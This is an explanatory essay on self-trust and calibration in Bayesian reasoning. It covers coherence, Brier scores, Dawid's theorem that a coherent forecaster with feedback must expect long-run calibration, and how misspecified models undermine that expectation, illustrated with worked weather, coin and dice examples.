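# Self-trust and expected self-calibration: when can a reasoner rely on its own beliefs?

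## What do coherence, calibration and self-trust mean?

In the theory of rational belief, self-trust is a reasoner's readiness to rely on its own current or future beliefs. A doctor relies on her own judgement when she treats a patient without a second opinion, and a computer program that could rewrite its own code relies on that code when it leaves it unchanged. It is hard for a reasoner to tell whether such reliance is deserved, because it has little except its own judgement to go on.

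Philosophers, statisticians and logicians have worked on the problem. Much of their work concerns the result that a reasoner whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must expect its forecasts to match the observed frequencies, even when the forecasts will not match.

### Credence and coherence

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Most philosophers who work with credences call themselves Bayesians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two rules that most of them accept. The first governs credences at a single time. No credence may be negative, the credences in a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities must sum to 1, and the credence in any claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. Credences that obey this rule are coherent.

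The usual argument for coherence is that incoherent credences can lead an agent to accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose an agent has credence 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its negation, which sum to 1.05. If the agent will pay for a bet in proportion to its credence, it will give $75 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent spends $105, collects $100 and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. If the agent's credences were coherent, no set of bets at prices matching them would guarantee a loss.

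The argument has known weaknesses. A person who hates gambling may refuse a good bet on something she firmly believes, so her bets need not match her credences. A sure loss of money is also a practical harm, and some philosophers think that is a poor reason to call a belief irrational. They prefer an argument from accuracy, which is that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible case. If we measure closeness by squared distance, the agent above would do better with credences of 0.725 and 0.275. Its total error would fall from 0.1525 to about 0.1513 if the claim is true, and from 1.0525 to about 1.0513 if it is false.

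Coherence puts few constraints on what a person believes about the world. A person can be coherent while being sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day, a case the statistician Joseph Kadane imagined in a comment on a 1982 paper by A. P. Dawid.

The other Bayesian rule, conditionalisation, governs how credences change when an agent learns new evidence. The agent sets its credence to zero in every possibility the evidence rules out, and multiplies its remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. Suppose someone gives credence 0.2 to steady rain tomorrow, 0.3 to showers and 0.5 to a dry day. If she later learns only that the day was not dry, her credences in steady rain and showers double to 0.4 and 0.6, and their ratio stays the same. The rule does not determine the starting credences, so after seeing a hundred black ravens, one coherent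 reasoner can become more confident that the next raven is black while another becomes less confident.

Before the news arrives, the same person can work out what to expect of her later credence in steady rain. If she will learn tomorrow only whether the day was dry, she thinks her credence is equally likely to rise to 0.4 or fall to 0. The average is 0.2, which is her credence now. Mathematicians call a sequence of uncertain quantities a martingale if the expected next value, given everything known so far, equals the present value.

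### Calibration

Calibration is how well credences match events, whereas coherence is how well they fit with one another. In Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Suppose a forecaster has the following record over 200 days.

| Stated chance of rain | Forecasts | Rainy days | Observed frequency | Gap |
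|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 62 | 62% | 8 points |
| 30% | 60 | 21 | 35% | 5 points |
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% | 0 points |

Her calibration curve plots the observed frequency of rain against the chance she stated. If she were perfectly calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal. As *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains, a point below the diagonal means the forecasts were too high, and a point above it means they were too low. This forecaster overestimates the chance of rain when she says 70% and slightly underestimates it when she says 30%.

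Expected calibration error summarizes the curve in one number, the average gap, with each gap weighted by its share of the forecasts. *Socrates Loss* (2026) describes it as the average vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal. Here half of the forecasts have a gap of 8 points, three tenths have a gap of 5 and the rest have none, so the error is 4 + 1.5 + 0 = 5.5 points.

Even if the days were independent and the true frequency after a 70% forecast were exactly 70%, luck alone would produce a gap of 8 points or more in about one in ten runs of 100 days. Statisticians therefore define calibration by true conditional probabilities and treat the observed gap as an estimate. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) writes the definition as E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where f(X) is the model's forecast based on information X, and Y is 1 if the event occurs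 and 0 if it does not. This means that among all cases that receive a given forecast, the event occurs with the forecast probability.

Estimating the error is harder in practice than in the table, because real forecasts rarely repeat the same round figures. The common remedy is to group nearby forecasts into bins, but the estimate then depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a forecaster says 60% and 80% equally often, and it rains 70% of the time after each. Both figures are wrong by 10 points, but if they share a bin, the average forecast and the frequency of rain are both 70%, so the measured error is zero. More data does not solve the problem in general. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem for the version of the error that squares the gaps. If a model's forecasts can take every value in some interval around a number c, then any method of estimating the error will, in the worst case,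 be off on average by at least c(1 − c)/2, however large the sample. For c = ½ that is 0.125, equivalent to a gap of about 35 points. The worst cases involve very irregular calibration curves. Good estimates are possible, but they require the assumption that the curve is reasonably smooth.

Calibration matters because it makes totals predictable. If each of 100 events pays $10 when it occurs, and calibrated forecasts give each a 60% chance, an agent can count on about $600 without knowing which events will occur. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) proves that if an agent's forecasts are calibrated within every group of events that carry the same payoff, the policy with the higher expected total also delivers the higher actual total. This condition is demanding, because a forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time overall may still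 be overconfident on exactly the days when a mistake does the most harm.

One reason forecasts can go wrong is misspecification, which means that the process that produces the data is not among the hypotheses the agent considers. For example, a forecaster might consider only models that treat each day's weather as independent, in a climate where wet days come in runs.

### Calibration and skill

A forecaster who knows that half the days in her city are wet, and so gives a 50% chance of rain every morning, is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Calibration doesn't distinguish her from a good forecaster, so we need another measure. The oldest is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better.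 Saying 50% every day scores 0.5² = 0.25. A calibrated forecaster in the same city who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the others scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

The score splits into two parts, a fact that the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces to work by Frederick Sanders in 1963. Take all the days with forecast p, and let o be the frequency of rain on them. Their average score is

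(p − o)² + o(1 − o).

The left-hand term is the squared calibration gap. The other term, called refinement, measures how mixed the days are. It is zero if they were all wet or all dry, and largest if they were half and half. On the days the forecaster in the table marked 70%, the squared gap is 0.0064 and the refinement is 0.2356, so her 8-point miscalibration accounts for less than 3% of her score on those days. Correcting every 70% to 62% after the fact would remove only the 0.0064.

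In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) use the split to argue that calibration alone is a bad test of expertise. In their example, rain falls on alternate days, and a forecaster says 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones. She is miscalibrated, since the actual frequencies are 100% and 0%. Yet her Brier score is 0.0625, far better than that of a calibrated colleague who always says 50%, because she has seen the pattern, even though she understates it. Foster and Hart also cite a theorem that Foster proved with Rakesh Vohra in 1998, which shows that a procedure using some randomness can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of meteorology.

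The 75% and 25% forecaster has discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to claims that turn out false. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, which gives guidance for medical researchers, explains AUROC as the probability that a model gives a higher figure to a randomly chosen case in which the event occurred than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.8 may be high in a field with strong predictors, while 0.6 may be high in a field without them.

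| Forecaster, where half the days are wet | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% or 10%, calibrated | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 75% on wet days, 25% on dry | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Someone who said 51% before every wet day and 49% before every dry one would also score a perfect 1, despite a calibration gap of 49 points. A high AUROC is therefore no reason to trust the stated probabilities.

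Another advantage of the Brier score over a calibration score is that it rewards honesty. If a forecaster's credence in rain is p and she announces c, her expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when she announces p. Seidenfeld (1985), in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, pointed out that a calibration score taken over a short run instead gives a forecaster an incentive to hedge, by announcing the predictable frequency of rain in some large class of days and ignoring what she knows about today.

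### Being calibrated, expecting to be, and trusting oneself

Whether an agent is calibrated depends on how its forecasts compare with what actually happens, not on whether it believes it is calibrated. Anyone with a long enough record of the forecasts and outcomes can investigate this.

Whether the agent expects to be calibrated depends on its credences. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before the next forecast must give probability 1 to her own long-run calibration. Kadane gives the extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that it rains on every odd-numbered day and no others. She is certain that her forecasts of 100% and 0% will all be right, but the next dry odd-numbered day will prove her wrong. Seidenfeld concluded that, because every coherent forecaster has this confidence, it gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another.

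Self-trust, in the sense of a willingness to act on one's beliefs without overriding or altering them, concerns choice. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies artificial agents that could modify themselves, and defines trust in terms of what such agents would choose. One agent trusts another, or its own later self, when it would not prefer to modify that agent given the opportunity. The definition needs a list of the available modifications, since an agent might refuse one change and welcome another. Philosophers have tended to look at the beliefs behind such a choice. Their best-known principle, Reflection, requires one's current credence in a claim, conditional on one's later credence in it being x, to be x.

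Even in ordinary cases, a person can have one of these without another. The forecaster who always says 50% correctly expects to be calibrated, but she would exchange her method for one that could tell wet days from dry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes the philosopher David Christensen's case of a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when someone reminds her that she has not slept for 36 hours. Her diagnoses may be as well calibrated as ever when she is this tired, but she has no way of knowing that, so she lowers her confidence and asks a colleague to look at the patient. Someone else may doubt her calibration without knowing whether her probabilities are too high or too low, and so may not expect any particular change to improve them.

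## Why must a coherent Bayesian expect to be calibrated?

Let Y be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it does not. A coherent forecaster's probability of rain is her expectation of Y given what she knows. Write I for the information she will have when she makes the forecast, and f for the forecast itself, so that f = E[Y | I]. It takes one line to show that she expects to be calibrated:

E[Y | f] = E[ E[Y | I] | f ] = E[f | f] = f.

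The first step averages over all the states of information that would lead her to the same forecast. Suppose she would forecast a 70% chance of rain on two kinds of morning, one with falling pressure and a dry wind, the other with steady pressure and a wet wind. She gives rain a 70% chance on both, so whatever mix of the two she expects, her own credence in rain on a morning when she says 70% is also 70%.

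Statisticians call a forecast with this property auto-calibrated. According to *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018), people can use an auto-calibrated forecast without correcting it for bias. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) gives an equivalent condition, that the forecast is the best possible one for somebody who knows only the forecast. Even a forecaster who always says 50% can meet this requirement.

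The same reasoning applies to estimates of unknown quantities, and programmers use it to check statistical software. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, from the guide to Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, describes the procedure. A computer draws a value for the unknown quantity from the model's starting probabilities, then simulates data using that value. Because the model is true of the simulated data, the original value is one more random draw from the model's updated probabilities, so a 90% interval must contain it 90% of the time. If the intervals contain it more or less often over many simulations, the software has an error.

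### Dawid's theorem

The one-line result is about an average over everything that might happen, so a forecaster needs a stronger result to be confident about her record in the one history that does happen. Dawid proved one in 1982. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), he says the work grew out of twice-yearly meetings between statisticians and senior doctors at the Royal College of Physicians. Discussions of probabilistic predictions there led him to ask when such predictions have any relationship to what people want to know.

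In Dawid's set-up, the forecaster knows a body of facts Bᵢ on day i. She forgets nothing, so each day's facts include all those of the day before. Mathematicians call a growing sequence of this kind a filtration. She also has a single probability distribution, Π, over everything she could ever learn. Let Yᵢ be 1 if it rains on day i and 0 if it does not. Her forecast for day i, which she makes the day before, is

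fᵢ = Π(Yᵢ = 1 | Bᵢ₋₁).

A critic now chooses which days to test her on, setting sᵢ = 1 to include day i and sᵢ = 0 to leave it out. Each choice may depend only on Bᵢ₋₁, the facts available before the outcome. Dawid calls such a selection rule admissible. The critic may choose every day, every odd-numbered day, every day that follows a wet one, or every day with a forecast between 69% and 71%. He may not choose just the days that turn out dry, because the frequency of rain on those days is zero whatever she forecast.

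Among the days up to day k, let nₖ be the number the critic has chosen, rₖ the proportion of them with rain, and aₖ the average forecast for them. The theorem is:

**If the selection rule is admissible, then with probability one under Π, rₖ − aₖ → 0 whenever nₖ → ∞.**

If the rule selects days with forecasts between 69% and 71%, the average forecast on those days must also lie in that range. The forecaster is therefore certain that, if she makes infinitely many such forecasts, the frequency of rain on those days will eventually stay within that range or arbitrarily close to it. The same holds for any other narrow range of forecasts, so she is certain that her long-run calibration curve will lie on the diagonal.

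The critic can run many tests at once. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) calls a forecaster computably calibrated if she passes the test for every selection rule that a computer could carry out. There are only countably many such rules, because there are only countably many computer programs. A coherent forecaster gives probability one to passing each test, and when countably many events each have probability one, the probability that they all occur is also one. She is therefore certain that she will pass all the tests.

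The event can also change from day to day. Each evening the forecaster might state a range she thinks has a 75% chance of containing tomorrow's highest temperature. The ranges will be wide in some seasons and narrow in others, but she is certain that in the long run 75% of them will contain the temperature.

The theorem does not guarantee that the frequency of rain will settle down. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, stresses that forecast errors can average out to zero even if the frequency of the event never stabilises. In a climate with one wet day, then two dry days, four wet, eight dry and so on, the overall frequency of rain swings for ever between about one third and two thirds. A forecaster who knows the pattern says 100% or 0% each day, so her average forecast always matches the frequency of rain to date.

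### The proof

The proof starts from the error on day i, Yᵢ − fᵢ. Since fᵢ is the forecaster's expectation of Yᵢ given everything she knows the day before, she always expects the next error to be zero. Divide the error on the first chosen day by 1, the error on the second by 2, the error on the third by 3, and so on, and ignore the days the critic leaves out. Call the running total Uₖ:

Uₖ = the sum of sᵢ(Yᵢ − fᵢ)/nᵢ over the days up to day k.

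The day before each outcome, the forecaster knows whether the critic has chosen that day and what the divisor will be. She therefore expects the next term to be zero, whatever the earlier terms were. This makes the running total a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value.

The total cannot wander far. The steps of a martingale are uncorrelated, so the expected square of the total is the sum of the expected squares of the steps. An event with probability f has variance f(1 − f), which is never more than ¼, and the step on the nth chosen day has a divisor of n. Therefore

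E[Uₖ²] ≤ ¼ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = π²/24 ≈ 0.41,

where π is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. The martingale convergence theorem states that a martingale whose expected square stays below a fixed bound converges to a finite limit with probability one. So the forecaster is certain that Uₖ will converge.

The last step uses Kronecker's lemma: if the sum x₁/1 + x₂/2 + x₃/3 + … converges, then the average (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n tends to zero. For example, if every x were 0.05, the average would stay at 0.05, but the sum would be 0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. Here the x's are the errors on the chosen days, and their average is rₖ − aₖ, the frequency of rain minus the average forecast. This difference must therefore tend to zero, which proves the theorem.

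The table follows both quantities through four chosen days.

| Chosen day | Forecast | Rain? | Error | Error divided by day number | Running total U | Average error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Yes | +0.30 | +0.300 | 0.300 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 70% | No | −0.70 | −0.350 | −0.050 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 60% | Yes | +0.40 | +0.133 | 0.083 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 20% | No | −0.20 | −0.050 | 0.033 | −0.05 |

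After four days, the frequency of rain is 50% and the average forecast is 55%, so the average error in the last column is −0.05.

Dawid's argument also implies that the forecaster is certain the gap will shrink faster than 1/nᵅ for any α below ½, where n is the number of chosen days. That is almost as fast as the error in an opinion poll shrinks with the number of people polled. The proof doesn't require the days to be independent or the climate to be stable.

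### Pratt's result and finite records

Dawid's theorem extends a result that the statistician John Pratt presented in an unpublished seminar paper at Harvard in 1962. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names the median of her distribution for the next day's highest temperature, the figure she thinks the temperature is equally likely to be above or below. By definition, her credence that the temperature will exceed the median is ½ given everything she knows, including whether it did so on each earlier day. Her credence that it will exceed the median on both of the next two days is therefore ½ × ½, and the same multiplication works for any number of days and any pattern of results. She therefore treats the results like independent tosses of a fair coin.

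The temperatures themselves need not be independent. Warm days tend to follow warm days, but the forecaster knows this and raises her median after a warm day. Her forecast already uses everything she can learn from the past about tomorrow, so her past errors don't help her predict the next one.

It follows that her probability that the temperature will exceed her median on 80 or more of the next 100 days is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If this happens anyway, an outsider would conclude that she guesses too low, unless her credences already allowed for such a record. But she has followed her own probabilities throughout, and they still give the next day's temperature an even chance of exceeding the median she names.

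The reasoning is the same for forecasts of 70%. Suppose she makes 400 of them and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. She expects 280 of the events to occur, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 9.2. She is therefore about 95% sure that between 262 and 298 will occur, a frequency between 65.5% and 74.5%. For 10,000 such forecasts, the range narrows to between 69.1% and 70.9%.

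If her forecasts vary, the gap between frequency and average forecast over n chosen forecasts still has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), because the errors are uncorrelated and each has a variance of at most ¼. For 400 forecasts, this bound is 2.5 percentage points.

### Why feedback matters

All these results depend on feedback, meaning that the forecaster learns how earlier forecasts turned out before she makes the next one. A historian without feedback might take 1,000 dates from a chronicle, all of which depend on her reading of its calendar. She thinks this reading is 70% likely to be right. If it is right, all the dates are correct, and if it is wrong, none are. Her credence in each date is 70%, and she expects 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 0% = 70% of them to be correct. But she is certain that the actual frequency of correct dates will be 0% or 100%.

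The one-line result holds for her, since she believes each date to which she assigns 70% has a 70% chance of being correct. Dawid's theorem does not apply, because she states all 1,000 credences before she checks any of the dates. If she checked the dates one at a time, she would say 70% for the first, learn whether her reading was right, and then say 100% or 0% for the other 999. This feedback would remove nearly all of the gap between her average forecast and the frequency of correct dates. The two would be 99.97% and 100% if all the dates are correct, and 0.07% and 0% if all are wrong.

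Weaker connections between claims cause the same problem. Suppose another historian thinks her sources are equally likely to be good or poor. If they are good, each date independently has an 80% chance of being correct, and if they are poor, each has a 60% chance. Her credence in each date is again 70%. Without feedback, she is nearly certain that the share of 1,000 dates that are correct will be within a few percentage points of either 60% or 80%, and so well away from 70%. With feedback, learning that one date is correct raises her forecast for the next to 71.4%, and as she checks more dates, her forecasts move towards whichever rate is right.

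Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed when a coherent person expects to be calibrated. With feedback, she always does. For the case without feedback, they considered exchangeable events, where her credence in any pattern of outcomes depends only on how many of the events occur, not on which ones. Both historians regard their dates as exchangeable. Without feedback, a person expects to be well calibrated on such events if and only if she regards them as independent. If she is unsure of the underlying rate, as the second historian is, she does not regard them as independent.

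This affects how to interpret experiments on overconfidence. Psychologists often ask people a long list of factual questions and compare their stated confidence with the proportion they get right. Without feedback, a coherent person might do badly on such a test, and know beforehand that she might. Kadane and Lichtenstein noted that earlier studies had not tested whether people regard the questions as independent, but they suspected that the findings of widespread overconfidence were still sound.

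Harrison (1977), in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis*, argued that a person who is unsure of her own calibration can never regard two questions as independent, even when their subjects have no obvious connection, because she is answering both. If she estimates the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, and learns that her first estimate was too low, she has some reason to think she guesses too low in general. Harrison thought that this kind of doubt is compatible with rational decisions, though it makes them harder to work out in practice.

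Dawid replied that a coherent forecaster who receives feedback cannot have this doubt. If she believes that she tends to guess too low, she must raise her next estimate before she states it, so the stated estimate has an expected error of zero. For the same reason, he argued that adjusting her stated probabilities later to fit her record would be incoherent.

### Expecting to move towards the truth

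A forecaster expects new evidence, on average, to leave her credence in any claim unchanged. But if the claim is true, evidence that bears on it will on average raise her credence, bringing it closer to the truth.

Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, illustrate this with a six-sided die. Alice has credence 0.9 that the die is fair and 0.1 that it is loaded so that a five comes up with probability 1/5 and each other face with probability 4/25. She throws it once. A five raises her credence that it is loaded to 2/17, or about 0.118, and any other face lowers it to 8/83, or about 0.096. If the die is loaded, there is an 80% chance that the throw will move her credence the wrong way. But the rise after a five is larger than the fall after another face, and the average is

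1/5 × 2/17 + 4/5 × 8/83 ≈ 0.10064,

slightly above the 0.1 she started with.

Francetich and Kreps prove that this always happens unless the evidence is irrelevant. Hart and Rinott (2020), in *Posterior Probabilities*, give a shorter proof. Let p be the agent's credence in a claim now, and q her credence after the evidence. By Bayes' rule, any particular value of q is q/p times as probable if the claim is true as it is by her present estimate. If the claim is true, then, high values of q are more likely than she supposes and low values less likely. When the average of q is weighted in this way it becomes E[q²]/p, which equals

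p + Var(q)/p.

The expected gain is the variance of her future credence, divided by her present credence. It is small for Alice because one throw can hardly change her credence.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing's wartime work. *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* (Good, 1965) credits him with a version about odds. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by some factor, and if the hypothesis is true, the expected logarithm of that factor is positive. For Alice, a five multiplies the odds that the die is loaded by 1.2, and any other face multiplies them by 0.96. Five throws of a loaded die produce on average one five and four other faces, which together multiply the odds by 1.2 × 0.96⁴ ≈ 1.019. After 1,000 throws in those proportions, the factor is about 45, and odds of 9 to 1 against the die being loaded have become about 5 to 1 in favour. Good concluded that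 looking at new evidence is never a mistake in expectation, if we ignore the resources it takes.

Evidence can still mislead, but seriously misleading evidence is rare. Francetich and Kreps show that if the die is loaded, the chance that Alice's credence that it is loaded will be below 0.001 after any given number of throws is at most ln 0.1/ln 0.001, or one third. Hart and Rinott's ratio shows that this chance is in fact below 1%, because if the die is loaded, the probability of her reaching any particular credence below 0.001 is less than a hundredth of the probability she assigned to reaching it before the first throw.

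The result has an important limit when a claim can be true in more than one way. Hart and Rinott give an example with three equally likely states, which we can think of as diseases A, B and C. Suppose that only B and C need treatment. A test comes back positive with probability 3/8 for A, 3/4 for B and 1/2 for C. The doctor starts with credence 2/3 that the patient needs treatment. A positive result raises it to 10/13 and a negative result lowers it to 6/11. If the patient has C, the two results are equally likely, so the doctor's credence averages about 0.657, slightly less than 2/3, even though the patient needs treatment. The average rises if the patient has B, and it also rises across B and C together. A reasoner can therefore expect to gain confidence in the true hypothesis when it is stated in full detail, but her confidence in a less detailed true claim may fall on average.

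### What the theorem assumes

Dawid's forecaster has a fixed prior, a probability distribution settled at the start over everything she might ever learn. In his comment on the paper, Kadane argued that nobody could write one down. A weather forecaster would have to anticipate every future observation and every new theory of meteorology, including when it will appear and how much it will change her mind. If she meets a theory she had not imagined and revises her probabilities to make room for it, her new forecasts no longer come from her original prior, so the proof does not cover them.

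She also has a perfect memory, which Kadane pointed out is easy to write in symbols and hard to achieve. The proof needs this because each new forecast must take past errors into account. A historian who checked the first date in the chronicle and then forgot the result would say 70% for the second, just as she would without feedback.

Each forecast must follow exactly from conditionalisation. Suppose that on certain mornings the forecaster's prior and evidence imply a 70% chance of rain, but she overreacts to dark clouds and announces 80%. By her original probabilities, she should expect rain on 70% of those days and expect a calibration test to reveal the mistake. Dawid also made the standard assumption that probabilities add up over infinite lists of exclusive possibilities as well as finite ones, though he believed the general conclusion would hold without it.

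The "probability one" in the theorem is the forecaster's own probability. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) describes the result as a self-audit, in which a forecaster who judges her forecasts by her own probabilities finds nothing to correct. Lu separates those probabilities, which he labels Q, from the law P that governs the data. The proof also works under P if each forecast equals P's conditional probability of the event, but coherence guarantees that equality only under Q. If her model of the weather is wrong, the gap between her forecasts and the frequency of rain may never close, even though she is certain that it will.

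## What happens when the agent's model of the world is wrong?

Dawid's forecaster uses the same probabilities to make her forecasts and to judge them, so she is just as certain that she will be calibrated in the long run when her model is bad as when it is good.

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that a statistician's model of how the data arose is almost never exactly right. More data usually reduce the effect of poorly chosen starting credences, but they generally do not correct a mistake in the list of hypotheses.

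### The nearest wrong hypothesis

In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) consider an agent who is sure that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and who considers the two equally likely. Suppose the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 30 heads and 20 tails, the odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. From then on, the agent gives heads a probability of almost exactly 80%, which remains about 20 points too high however many more tosses it sees.

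The hypothesis that wins is the one closest to the truth by a measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P* is the true distribution of an outcome y and P is a hypothesis about it, the divergence of P from P* is

D(P*‖P) = the average, under P*, of log [P*(y)/P(y)].

It is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. For a coin with a true chance of heads p and a hypothesised chance q, the formula becomes

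p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

When p is 0.6, this gives 0.15 bits for the 80% hypothesis and 0.55 bits for the 20% hypothesis. On average, each toss adds the difference, 0.4 bits, to the weight of evidence for the 80% hypothesis.

An agent's posterior is its credences after it has seen the data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior eventually concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses even when none of them is true. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that in smooth models with finitely many unknown quantities, the posterior approaches a normal (bell-shaped) curve that narrows around the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*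 (2006) has a similar result for models with infinitely many unknowns.

Two hypotheses can also be equally near the truth, and then the agent may never settle. If the coin is fair, the 20% and 80% hypotheses both have a divergence of 0.32 bits. The odds depend only on the number of heads minus the number of tails, which drifts up and down without limit. After 1,000 tosses, there is an 87% chance that the agent is more than 99.9% sure of one hypothesis, although both are equally bad. If the tosses never stop, it will change its mind infinitely often. Berk gave an example of this kind of failure to converge.

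### Repeated readings

A model can lead to a good estimate and still mislead an agent about how precise that estimate is. Suppose a technician has 100 thermometer readings of a tank. Each reading is the true temperature plus a normally distributed error with variance 1, and she believes the errors are independent. The average of 100 independent readings has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. If she had no strong opinion about the temperature beforehand, her 95% interval is the average plus or minus 0.196.

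But a fault in the logging software has recorded each of ten readings ten times. Her average is therefore the average of only ten independent readings, and its standard deviation is 1/√10 ≈ 0.316. Her interval extends only 0.196/0.316 = 0.62 standard deviations on either side of the average. A normally distributed quantity falls within 0.62 standard deviations of its mean about 46% of the time, so her 95% intervals contain the true temperature only that often.

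A longer log would not help. With 1,000 readings, again in groups of ten copies, the width of her interval and the true standard deviation of the average would shrink by the same factor, so the coverage would still be 46%. Anyone who looked down the list would notice the copies, but under her model the average contains all the information in the readings about the temperature, so the repetition does not change her interval.

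Kleijn and van der Vaart gave the general form of this example. An agent assumes that each observation has a variance of 1 when it is really σ², so its intervals are too narrow or too wide by a factor of σ. Depending on σ, the true coverage of a 95% interval can be arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%. Copying each reading ten times has the same effect on the average as a variance of 10.

### A pattern outside the model

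Dawid gave an example of forecasts that look calibrated until someone tests them on the right days. A forecaster treats each day's weather as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and at the start considers every bias equally likely. After n days, r of them wet, her probability of rain tomorrow is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose the weather is in fact a Markov chain, meaning that each day's weather depends only on the previous day's, and that it repeats the previous day's with probability 90%. In the long run half the days are wet, and her forecasts settle at 50%.

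| Days tested | Forecast | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 50% | 50% |
| Days after a wet day | 50% | 90% |
| Days after a dry day | 50% | 10% |

She is certain that she would pass all three tests in the long run. Even after seeing rain on 90 of 100 days that followed a wet day, she forecasts about 50%, because her model uses only the number of wet days and ignores their order.

She would have discovered the pattern quickly if she had given it any credence at all. Suppose she had assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that each day repeats the last with probability 90%, and the rest to a fair coin. Each repeat multiplies the odds on the Markov hypothesis by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each change of weather multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The average evidence per day is

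0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.53 bits.

Overcoming odds of 999 to 1 against takes about 10 bits of evidence, so she reaches even odds after about 19 observations. A typical run of that length has 17 repeats and 2 changes, which multiply the odds by 1.8¹⁷ × 0.2² ≈ 874. Another such run would bring the odds to about 760 to 1 in favour. If her prior had been one in a million, she would have needed about 38 observations to reach even odds, only twice as many.

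The larger model also misses some patterns. Suppose the weather repeats 99% of the time in winter and 81% in summer. Over the whole year the rate is 90%, so her new forecasts pass the test on days after wet days. In winter, though, she says 90% after a wet day and it rains 99% of the time. She has no hypothesis about seasons, and she is certain she would pass a test confined to winter.

### A grain of truth

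One condition does justify the forecaster's confidence. Her prior contains a grain of truth if it gives some positive probability ε to the process that actually produces the data. Let Π(A) be her prior probability of an event A, and P(A) its probability under the true process. Her prior is a weighted average of her hypotheses, and the true one contributes εP(A) to it. So Π(A) is at least εP(A), which means that

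P(A) ≤ Π(A)/ε.

Dawid's theorem shows that Π gives probability zero to her being miscalibrated in the long run. If Π contains a grain of truth, the real probability is also zero. The inequality also applies to finite records. If ε is 1 in 1,000 and she thinks she has one chance in a million of failing some test, her real chance of failing is at most 1 in 1,000.

She can be calibrated without meeting the condition. For example, a uniform prior over coin biases gives zero probability to each exact bias. But Dawid shows that if she uses this prior and the days really are independent with a constant chance of rain, her forecasts approach that chance and are calibrated.

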